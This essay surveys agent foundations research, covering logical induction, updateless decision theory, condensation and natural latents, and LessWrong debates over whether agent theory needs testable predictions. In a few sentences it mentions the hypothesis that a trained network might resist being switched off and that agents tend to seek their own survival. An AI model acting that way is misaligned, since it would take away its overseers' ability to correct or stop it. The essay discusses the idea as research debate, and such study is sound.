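MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the last part of the series in which Demski and Garrabrant introduced Emmy the robot, comes closer to valuing the puzzles for themselves. It presents embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle and recommends curiosity as a working attitude, because a researcher who thinks only about impact is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion, while a curious one keeps going back to the assumptions. But it also says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for the work. The ultimate reason is the fear that developers will build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts,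 and that they won't find better ones just by making systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains without understanding anything.

Clarity is therefore an intermediate goal for MIRI. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people had to detect deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, and that demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible gave only weak support. Shah's argument about levels challenges the expected usefulness of these theories, and it could be right even if every one of them clears up the confusion it was meant to.

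### Logical induction

The best example of a success is logical induction. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies every mathematical truth. So a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%, but probability theory doesn't allow that answer. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

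Garrabrant and colleagues next set out what a solution would have to do. They collected 17 properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner with limited time to think. For example, its probabilities should be computable and become consistent in the long run. About 30% of the claims it assigns a probability of 30% should be true. It should expect its future opinions to be better than its present ones. Nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against it in practice.

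"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets prices at which it will both buy and sell, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders every day.

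A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could win. More exactly, the trader's holdings on each day n have a value under every way of calling sentences true or false that does not contradict, by simple logic, what the theorem prover has proved by that day. Exploitation means that these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, where "efficiently computable" means that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, notes that the definition doesn't depend on this particular notion of efficiency. It also gives the main theorem, that for any such theorem prover there is a computable sequence of prices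 that meets the criterion.

This new criterion weakens the old ban on Dutch books, which no real reasoner can obey. It forbids only the mistakes that a reasonably fast program could profit from forever.

Many of the other properties follow because a trader could exploit a reasoner that lacked them. Suppose the price of some sentence never settles but keeps dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60. A trader can buy one share when the price is low, sell it when the price is high, and make at least 20 cents each time. It never owns more than one share, so its possible losses are small, while its profits grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so every price must eventually settle. The proof depends on the one-share cap. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit from each batch, but it would risk more and more money and so would not count as exploiting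 the market.

Or suppose the theorem prover has shown that two sentences can't both be true. A share in each costs 30 cents, and a share in "at least one of them is true" costs 50. A trader can sell one share of each sentence for 60 cents in total, buy the combined share for 50, and keep 10 cents whether or not either sentence is true, because the share it bought pays out exactly when one of the shares it sold does. If the prices stayed that way, the trader could do this every day without knowing what the sentences are about.

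Sentences that refer to their own price seem to pose a greater problem. One example is a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, no price would balance the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a balancing price exists. To construct a logical inductor, they list all the efficient traders, include more of them every day, limit how much each can lose, and add up their orders. Then they look for prices at which the combined order can make almost no money.

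Garrabrant and colleagues designed this algorithm to have just two of the 17 properties, computability and practical resistance to Dutch books. Ten more follow from the criterion. The result counts as unification because philosophers and mathematicians had proposed many of these properties separately, several of them in the 1950s and 1960s, and they turned out to be consequences of one condition. Most of the properties are much older than the theory, so nobody invented them to make it look good. However, Garrabrant and colleagues chose which properties to list, so "12 out of 17" should not be read as a score.

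The original puzzle is mostly gone, because there is now a definite sense in which someone can be 10% sure of a digit of π and still be reasoning well. The paper excited Soares because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, not because of any particular theorem. A few years earlier, nobody could write down such a theory, even in principle.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the method impractical and its running time "abysmal". They also prove that no implementation can give a computable guarantee of how soon its prices become accurate. If someone could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99%, another after which it stays above 99.9%, and so on, they could work out whether any given sentence is provable. They would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price is too low for a provable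 sentence. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 100%. But logicians have shown that there is no general method for telling which sentences are provable.

Logical induction also leaves several of the 17 properties unmet. It has no way to choose which questions to work on, so nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. It finds new theories only by running through every efficient way of detecting a pattern, which doesn't explain how Einstein thought of general relativity. It also isn't guaranteed to give reasonable answers about what would follow if something false were true. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unusual kind. A logical inductor might assign reasonable probabilities to such claims until it receives a proof of the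 theorem. After that, its probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and nobody has proved that its conditional probabilities stay reasonable. The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs an answer of this sort about the banknote it won't take, so that puzzle about choice remains unsolved even though the theory resolved the related puzzle about belief.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is a more doubtful case. It deals with problems such as counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the player $10,000, but only if he predicts that the player would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 =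 $4,950, and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. So an agent that takes account of how the coin landed will refuse, even though before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

A UDT agent pays. On the account in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, its decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and finding out which one it is in makes no difference. In symbols, an ordinary agent that has observed e chooses the action a with the highest value of

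Σ P(w | e) × U(a, w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. A UDT agent chooses a policy π, which is a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make, and it picks the one with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(π, w).

It then follows the rule, whatever it sees.

UDT also looked like unification. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) recalled that it had seemed to solve several problems elegantly at once, including counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a psychological twin, and anthropic reasoning (what to infer from the fact that one exists as an observer). But he was now unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. He suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present functional decision theory, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have been more interested to hear that decision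 theory was more puzzling than anyone had realized. He added that this was probably unfair to MIRI, since he had seen drafts and didn't think he had objected at the time.

Dai listed seven problems and considered most of them wide open. One concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, both might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose players are paired at random from a large population in which 90% are UDT agents and 10% follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. Players can't tell who is who. The UDT agents reason that the others like them will choose as they do, so they cooperate and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, more than the 1 point they would get if they all defected. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 ×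 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A causal agent in this population has no reason to become a UDT agent, so Dai asked on what basis anyone could call UDT an advance.

One commenter replied that this was no special problem for UDT. You always have an advantage if other people believe their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't, just as you do if only you know that cheating is possible. Another commenter, who works on infra-Bayesianism (a theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions rather than a single one), argued that all seven problems reduce to two unsolved problems in that theory. This commenter thought progress there had confirmed the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations. Dai was not persuaded. In his experience, an approach to a philosophical question may seem close to a solution before a bunch of new problems turns up.

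Exposing new questions counts as progress if people who reject the theory would also have to answer them. One of Dai's problems concerns indexical values, such as wanting something for *me* in particular. Before stepping into a copying machine, a selfish person may want the two copies to share their money fairly, but afterwards each copy will want all of it. Anyone with selfish values faces this conflict, whatever they think of UDT, so people learn something from a theory that exposes it. Another problem is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do. That problem exists only because of how UDT works, so it counts against the theory.

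UDT has therefore done well at finding where the accepted concepts fail, but worse at supplying something that meets the requirements. Even the infra-Bayesian commenter did not claim that any of the old attempts to formalize UDT was correct. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a rival diagnosis of the original puzzles. It treats them as questions about something like cooperating with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory, and claims to reach exactly the same recommendations. If that is right, a person can accept all of UDT's recommendations and still think it misdescribes the confusion, so agreement about what to do in the puzzle cases does not settle which explanation is clearer.

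### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a more recent claim to unification. It is about concepts, or more exactly latent variables, which a reasoner posits to explain data but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Its aim, as Demski (2025) described it in a review called *Condensation*, fits the clarity standard well, since whoever understands the theory should feel that they now see how latent variables work.

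Demski contrasts condensation with compression. The shortest possible record of some data may be an unreadable jumble, because a good compression scheme only has to reproduce everything at once. Condensation measures how much one has to look up to answer particular questions. He imagines an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Guests ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The less text the clerk fetches, the better the score.

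Suppose a question about fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own and 20 pages on differential equations, while a question about population dynamics needs 25 pages of its own and the same 20. The table shows how many pages a clerk fetches under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for each question | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Everything in one notebook | 75 | 75 | 75 |
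| Differential equations in a notebook of their own | 50 | 45 | 75 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others in every column, and it is also the one that picks out differential equations as a concept. In the full theory, latent variables replace notebooks, and entropy (the expected amount of information) replaces the number of pages. The score for a set of questions is never lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect when it reaches that minimum. Eisenstat proved that two systems of latent variables approximately correspond if both are nearly perfect condensations of the same material. People who organize the same material well enough should therefore be able to translate each other's concepts.

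John Wentworth's work on natural latents has a similar goal. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but use different latent variables, and ask when one agent can be sure of expressing its variables in terms of the other's. For this, the variable has to account for everything the parts of the environment have in common, and each part has to be enough to work the variable out. In an example from an informal post, also called *Natural Latents*, what is true of dogs in general, apart from the details of any particular dog, would be a natural latent between individual dogs. Anyone with a natural latent can turn it into a simple condensation, with one notebook for what all the questions share and another for what is left over in each. Condensation is more general because it also handles concepts that overlap or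 nest.

Demski was excited by the theory but also criticized it. Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores how much computation is needed, as many models of rationality do. He also found the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by its results. If two questions count as a single, more complicated question, and the clerk may use instructions to decide what to fetch, then the best plan is to write out every answer separately and fetch only the one needed, which eliminates the shared concepts. Demski thought that also penalizing storage might bring them back, but that would be a different theory.

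He said the best way to check condensation was to work through examples and see whether the latent variables it selects are the ones people find meaningful. Eisenstat had done some of this, and Demski wanted many more cases. So the theory has a mathematical object and a theorem, but people have only begun to return to the original question of what concepts are. *Elementary Condensation*, an outside reader's account from April 2026, gives the theory's rough message as "there is a right answer" to the question of which concepts are in some data. That summary is fair when the data have a good condensation, but some data have none.

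### When a formalism captures the wrong thing

The worst danger in this kind of research is mistaking a precise definition for understanding when it captures the wrong thing. Garrabrant and colleagues give a simple example. A reasoner's beliefs can become consistent in the limit, as its thinking time grows, even if it is 100% sure that a program will output 0 and 100% sure that it will output 1 until it can run the program. Requiring consistency in the limit seems natural and is exact, but it leaves out most of what people wanted, so Garrabrant and colleagues also asked for approximate consistency before the limit. Looking for an absurd object that fits the definition helps catch this kind of error.

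Intuitions about what a solution must do can also be wrong. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim hold should approach certainty that the claim is true. No computable reasoner can have this property, which is one of the 17, and also be consistent in the limit, even though the property sounds hard to deny. Mathematics is a good check on such intuitions because an impossibility proof shows that people must give up something they thought was obvious, although it doesn't show which thing.

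Sometimes a theory's terms are unclear before any mathematics begins. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post linking to Soares's update, John Maxwell suggested that MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization". In machine learning, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used it for that and also for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common. If he was right, a theorem about the mathematical kind of optimization could be mistaken for a result about agents.

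Eisenstat's theory, condensation, may have captured something he did not intend. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wanted a theory of what different minds can share, without supposing a correct representation. Yet his own mathematics gives conditions under which there is a single correct set of latent variables, apart from relabelling. Either the mathematics has shown that his original view was mistaken, or it doesn't express that view, and the theorem doesn't establish which. One commenter on Demski's review said that theories of this kind generally need assumptions to prove anything, that these assumptions narrow the theorems in ways that make them easy to misread, and that the resulting theory leaves out something very important, such as computational cost. The commenter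 admitted to being bad at mathematics, but Demski's own list of limitations includes both an assumption he couldn't justify and the omission of computational cost.

Soares's historical examples also suggest that formalizing too early is risky. Faraday had already discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects when Maxwell wrote his equations, so Maxwell could check the equations against hundreds of pages of results. Beyond puzzle cases and intuitions, theorists of agency have much less to check their theories against.

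Other people are the best protection, because a critic can choose examples that expose errors the theorist's own examples miss. During the exchange about UDT, the infra-Bayesian commenter claimed that the kind of agents they were studying would end up with efficient outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Dai asked for the details of a particular three-player game. While writing them out, the commenter found that the claim was not always true, and apologized for sharing something half-baked.

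MIRI made this harder in 2018, when it decided to keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to publish. Soares listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks, but judged that the policy would speed up research overall. He also apologized for his academic papers, which he said poorly explained what he had been confused about beforehand. That is a serious omission under the clarity standard, because a reader who doesn't know what the confusion was can't tell whether the result removes it.

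Agreement between separate theories is a further check. Condensation and natural latents start from different questions, and both imply that good reasoners will share concepts under certain conditions. This is some evidence that neither result is an accident of its definitions. But neither theory accounts for how much computation reasoning takes. A trained network has to limit its computation, so the theories' agreement is no evidence that it will divide up the world in the same way.

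## Whether a theory of agency must make predictions

Two theories of agency can agree with each other and both be wrong about every trained system, so critics usually ask for predictions. A correct prediction is good evidence for a theory if it was made before the result was known, it was specific enough to fail, and people who reject the theory would have expected something else.

The last two conditions follow from ordinary probability. Suppose a theory gives some result a probability of 90% and its best rival gives it 30%. If the result occurs, the odds on the theory against its rival rise by a factor of 90/30 = 3. If it doesn't occur, they fall by a factor of 70/10 = 7. But if both theories give the result a probability of 99%, observing it doesn't change the odds.

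In this calculation, an old observation supports a theory as much as a new one does, provided the theory really implies the 90%. Predictions made in advance are useful because people who already know a result are bad at judging what they would have expected without it.

Expected utility theory has particular trouble meeting the condition that a prediction must be able to fail. If a utility function may assign any value to any complete history of events, every possible course of behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history in which the person does what she in fact does and 0 to all the others. Even someone who pays three cents to trade her way back to the same piece of fruit is maximizing utility if she enjoys trading. A theorist can make a claim that could turn out false only by saying beforehand what the agent cares about, for instance only its money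 and which fruit it ends up with.

### What utility theory has predicted

In a 2021 written debate on the dangers of advanced AI, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether a theory of agency must make predictions. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected very capable AI systems to choose actions for their consequences, and he regarded expected utility theory as the more technical form of that idea. Ngo asked whether the theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it, or whether it had predicted anything else.

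Yudkowsky said the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and those brains also got people to the Moon. He thought they could do this because the structure that makes behaviour coherent is simple, so it carries over to very different situations. Ngo answered that he was asking for successful predictions, not evidence in general.

Yudkowsky replied that such predictions are rare because people had already come up with shallower versions of everything the deep theory implies. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically implies this, even if a sceptic will call it common sense, and organisms might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. Utility theory likewise implies that people want some things more than others, consider some possibilities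 more likely than others, and prefer actions that will probably get them what they want most. It also implies that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops him from making it.

Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about machines. If developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible courses of events, and to multiply the two kinds of weight together when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers could check this if they could read such weights inside a network. But Yudkowsky qualified the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", which makes it hard to say what would refute it, and in 2021 it was still unconfirmed.

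Ngo pointed out that people still derive new predictions from the theory of evolution, and thought a theory as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed should allow the same. He said it would be very strange if a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can yet check did not help people understand things they can check. Yudkowsky answered that his expectation of catastrophe rested on claims no more exotic than the everyday ones. Ngo's best reply was that they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had derived that expectation correctly. Someone can agree that people want some things more than others and still doubt that a trained network will resist being switched off.

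Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction from the theory of probability, and Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem. This theorem implies, for example, that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time, which can be checked by experiment. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, including rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. One such rule for hiring is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then take the next one who is better than all of them. It finds the best of a hundred candidates about 37% of the time. But he thought this way of scoring made success too easy to claim and had little to do with whether AGI would contain anything of the kind. He was right about that, because the rule's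 success shows how to hire well, but not how any particular employer or network makes decisions.

Yudkowsky's better defence was that there is little data. He counted only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and people have already seen what both do. He argued that a researcher can either try to reason validly about what each theory implies for these two cases, or give up on theory out of modesty and rely on some other theory without admitting it. *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates this danger with a parable in which a spokesperson for a pyramid scheme tells people to ignore elaborate theories about the founder's finances and look at the record, which is that every investor so far has received 144% of their money after two years. Anyone who expects the next investors to do as well is also assuming something about the finances.

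Ngo thought the shortage of examples made the lack of predictions worse. If there are only two examples, then nobody having used the theory to predict anything new about either is a major omission. There may also be more data than Yudkowsky allowed. Ngo has since argued, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, that agents of every size follow the same "scale-free" principles, and that technical alignment researchers can therefore learn from what is known about economies, societies and political systems. If so, a theorist could test a claim about agents on firms or governments without waiting for a new kind of mind.

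Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. Ngo called the absence of predictions a large warning sign, since people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and testable predictions are nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he already allowed for that by being less confident in the theory than he would be in thermodynamics. He compared his position to being lost in a forest, where he would make his best guess at which way is north rather than lament the lack of a tested theory of forests. Soares, the moderator, suggested that they disagreed about which conclusions a person may draw from which observations.

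Yudkowsky is right that old evidence counts and that people must sometimes act on untested theories. But that defence works best for the modest claims, which hardly anyone disputes. Conclusions that go further depend more on the theorist's own judgment of what the theory implies, and other people use advance predictions to check that judgment.

### The case for working without experiments

Alex Altair, who studies agent theory at a research group called Dovetail, gave a different defence on LessWrong in August 2025. He argued that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, whereas mathematicians may study any axioms, even ones that describe nothing real. But he doesn't work as scientists do, by finding laws that explain their observations and testing them on new ones, and being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like being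 asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to state and prove theorems.

One of his reasons is that the agents he wants to understand don't exist. He thinks powerful agents would be deadly by default, so nobody should build one to see what happens. He also doesn't think he can learn what he needs from existing models, because they don't show the phenomenon. He said others in AI safety can usefully experiment on those models because they ask different questions, such as in what ways the models are dangerous.

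His other reason is that he lacks understanding, not data. Early chemists could not have worked out the nature of matter by thought alone, because everyday observations fit too many theories. Altair thinks agents are different. He has spent decades among people, and he believes the answers to his questions already follow from what everyone knows, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He also thinks the usual order of science is reversed for AI. Researchers already know the laws that govern AI systems, which are the mathematics of computation and the design of the learning algorithms, and want to find out what phenomena will result, such as how many systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency for agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money or their own survival.

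Altair's precedents are cosmologists, who worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Both relied heavily on observation. Cosmologists predicted in 1948 that faint radiation should fill space, and astronomers detected it in the 1960s. Before the first reactor ran in 1942, physicists had measured how neutrons behave in smaller piles of uranium and graphite. These precedents show that people can understand something without first making it happen, but in each case they had tested parts of the theory against things they could observe or measure.

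### Humans, current models and string theory

An anonymous critic, who wrote the longest reply in the LessWrong thread and disclaimed any involvement in AI safety, argued that theories of agency can also be tested on things that already exist. Humans are generally intelligent and at least sometimes behave as agents. Current AI models are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and anyone can run experiments on them cheaply. The critic asked why a theory that makes no predictions about either should be reliable for the first really powerful AI. The critic also quoted Soares himself, who expects the first minds people make to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal. A theory that doesn't apply to people because they are too messy may not apply to such a machine for the same reason.

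The critic also denied that theorists already have enough data. People resemble ideal agents in some aspects of their thinking but not in others, and the critic thought the most important question agent theory could answer might be which aspects those are. Altair's claim that existing models don't show agency answers part of that question. He was describing the systems of mid-2025, so someone would have to check the claim again for each new generation.

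The critic complained more broadly that admirers of mathematics have a selective view of the history of science. They remember the abstract ideas that later proved useful and never hear about the rest, though the great majority of pure mathematics will never have an application. They also love the story that Einstein would have trusted general relativity even if the astronomer Arthur Eddington's observations had contradicted it. The critic considered this a single unrepresentative story, and thought that physics may be a poor model for the study of minds.

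Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thought. It included Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, Turing machines, and Landauer's limit, which is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. It also included Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, a solid whose structure does not simply repeat. In aysja's view, selection was not a special problem for theory, since most experiments are forgotten too, and counting failures does not measure how much the successes were worth.

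Both could be right, since they were answering different questions. Suppose 1 abstract theory in 100 succeeds, and a success is worth 1,000 times what a theory costs to develop. Such theories would be worth developing, because each returns ten times its cost on average. But nobody should trust a particular theory before testing it, because there is a 99% chance that it will fail.

The critic answered that the ideas on the list succeeded because scientists went on to check and correct them by experiment. That is true of many of them. For example, Rolf Landauer published his limit in 1961, and physicists confirmed it in the laboratory about fifty years later. The list is therefore good evidence that testing can come late, but much weaker evidence that a theory doesn't need to be tested at all.

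Altair's reply to the critic was more moderate than his post. He wrote that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match the world, and he will look for concrete ways to apply his theory when he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not yet have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. He also said he was trying to find a theory "that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems".

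This is hard to reconcile with Altair's remark that existing models don't show the phenomenon, unless the finished theory also specifies which systems are agents and to what degree. Such a theory could be tested even on weak agents. For example, if it implied that some model pursues goals only within a single conversation, an experimenter could look for goals that last longer. So Altair accepts that the finished theory must make predictions and objects only to requiring them now.

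The statement about testable predictions was a response to Nate Showell, who had compared agent theory to string theory, an attempt by physicists to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. Drawing on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms of string theory, he argued that both fields have chosen subjects that put their theories out of reach of experiment. String theorists study distances far too small for any existing instrument, and agent theorists study idealized superintelligent systems. In his view, string theorists use known particles mainly as targets to fit their models to afterwards, and agent theorists use humans and existing AI the same way.

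Altair called this a misconception, since he wanted to understand agency in general. Showell replied that he was describing the method, not the aim, and that he doubted the field's idealized models were relevant because it kept failing to connect them to real systems. Altair denied that the description fitted his own method, or most of what Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo or Wentworth do. Wyeth, who had studied what happens when AIXI predicts its own actions, countered the charge that nobody makes predictions with one of his own. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at forecasting sequences generated by random programs, and he said that an experiment had apparently confirmed this.

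The comparison with string theory overlooks the fact that string theory has a clearer test than agent theory. Another commenter explained that string theory allows many possible universes with the right kinds of particles and interactions, but must also give the right masses and force strengths, which are hard to calculate. String theorists therefore know which measured numbers their theory has to reproduce, whereas agent theorists have not agreed on any such list. But agent theorists can gather evidence more easily, because anyone can watch people, firms and AI systems make decisions, which requires no bigger particle accelerator.

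### What Turing's case shows

Altair thinks the field closest to his work is computer science. Computation is the same whether silicon chips or gears carry it out. He argued that once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress without checking with reality. Archimedes could not have found the theory of computation, because nothing in his experience pointed towards the idea of a computing machine. But people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have found it without inventing transistors. Altair also noted that people have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building real quantum computers.

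Altair had written that Alan Turing developed the theory of computability to build better computers, and that Turing obviously had considerable experience with them. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement in a certain system of logic is provable. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version and was glad of the correction.

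In 1936, "computer" still usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Turing analysed what such a person does with pencil and paper and reduced it to a few basic operations. His imaginary machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape as long as it needs. At each step it reads one symbol, may replace it, moves one square along the tape, and changes state. Turing then proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert's decision problem.

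The correction helps Altair in one way, since it means a theory of great practical importance came from someone who wasn't aiming for practical use. But computability theory also does well by the prediction standard. If Turing's definition captures everything a mechanical procedure can do, then no computer will ever compute a function that his machines can't. One working device could refute that, and nobody has built one in the ninety years since. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post that its author describes as incoherent, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asking whether this thesis is a claim about physical reality, a claim about the meaning of "computable", or some of both. Insofar as it is about physical reality, Turing made a very bold prediction that has held up.

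Definitions also rarely work as well as Turing's. Alonzo Church had defined computable functions differently, using a notation called the lambda calculus, and Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Agent theorists have no similar result for agency. Altair himself wrote that they aren't totally sure what they are trying to define. The Kantian post also quotes an exchange on what it means for an agent to be coherent. It might mean that a single fixed utility function explains the agent's behaviour well, that its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, or that it doesn't undermine itself. A participant wanted a monograph to work out which of these notions are equivalent, and some of them probably aren't. For example, a man who builds a wall every morning and knocks it down every evening is maximizing a utility function that values having the wall only during the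 day, but most people would say that he undermines himself.

The anonymous critic therefore suspected that computation is an exception. The critic quoted Conor Leahy, who works on AI safety, as saying that although there turned out to be a correct way to think about computation, there may be no correct theory of how to do philosophy, just as there may be no "right preferences". Anyone who treats Turing's success as a reason to expect a theory of agency is assuming that people can formalize agency as neatly as computation.

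Mateusz Bagiński was more sympathetic to Altair but also thought the question was open. Agency might turn out to be more like a complex system, about which people can prove some neat results but must learn the rest from observation and simulation. His example was Kleiber's law, that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. The biologist Max Kleiber found the pattern in measurements. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the way networks such as blood vessels supply a body, which they would not have known to attempt without the measurements.

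Even in computer science, theorists sometimes need facts about the world. The critic's example was complexity theory, in which a procedure counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A procedure that needs 10³⁰ × n steps for a problem of size n is efficient by this definition, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to finish it when n is 1. A procedure that needs 1.001ⁿ steps is not efficient, but when n is 10,000 it takes about 22,000 steps, which the same computer would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The definition is still useful because the procedures people find are rarely so extreme, but they learned this from experience, and no theorem guarantees it.

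### Whether agent theory can stand on its own

In the June 2026 LessWrong series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 rejected the moderate view that agent theory just needs more empirical grounding. Fernand0 argued that future textbooks will either have a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency, like the one for computability, or they won't. If they will, the theory needs no data, since nobody improves the theory of computability by building a computer. Otherwise there is no such field, and researchers should drop the idea and direct their experiments at whatever remains.

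Fernand0 described several ways the field might fail to exist. The task might be meaningless. "Agency" might be a confused label for several different things, as if someone in the early 1800s had looked for one explanation of the blue of the sky, of lapis lazuli and of Romantic poetry. Or the concept might make sense only inside some larger theory and change with it. Another post in the series explains why the moderate view looks attractive. Believers in the field and skeptics can agree that it contains some rubbish and that experiments would improve some of that rubbish. But believers expect failed attempts in any young field, while skeptics take the rubbish as evidence against the whole enterprise.

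The main reply, from one commenter, was that a theory can be valid without any data but must describe the actual problem to help solve it. For example, Euclid's theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees follows from his axioms, and no measurement can refute it. But an explorer who walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns a right angle, walks a quarter of the way round the world, turns another right angle and returns to the pole has made a triangle whose angles add up to 270 degrees. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the surface of the Earth, and the explorer couldn't have learned this from Euclid.

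Ngo and Yudkowsky ran into the same problem in 2021. Yudkowsky admitted that in his old arguments about how AI would become powerful, he had focused on machines improving themselves and overlooked the more boring possibility of rapid progress from huge amounts of computing power. He thought his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that using such an argument to forecast events means assuming that nothing else will make its subject less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, the forecast is wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and said such assumptions should be stated explicitly.

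Fernand0 partly anticipated the reply and accepted that people might want data to decide which parts of a theory are worth pursuing or how to implement its results, but counted this as work outside the theory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the field ends. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem about agents applies to a particular network needs the data whether or not gathering it counts as part of the field.

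A more interesting response in the same discussion was that people might come to understand some powerful but simply built agents and use them for protection against messier, weaker ones, much as chemists can make simple materials without being able to analyze every compound. This returns to the hope of building one well-understood system, but someone would still have to check that it fits the theory.

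The dilemma also leaves out how people find a theory. Probability theory is now self-contained, but Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began it in 1654 with questions about gambling, where they had a good idea of what the answers should look like. Finding the right definitions for a theory of agency could likewise take many observations, even if the finished theory needs none. A footnote by Fernand0 also allows for a middle outcome, in which there are true things to say about agents in general but too few to solve alignment. Such a theory would still need data, just as the abstract idea of evolution is of little practical use without facts about life on Earth.

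### Which theory does a language model follow?

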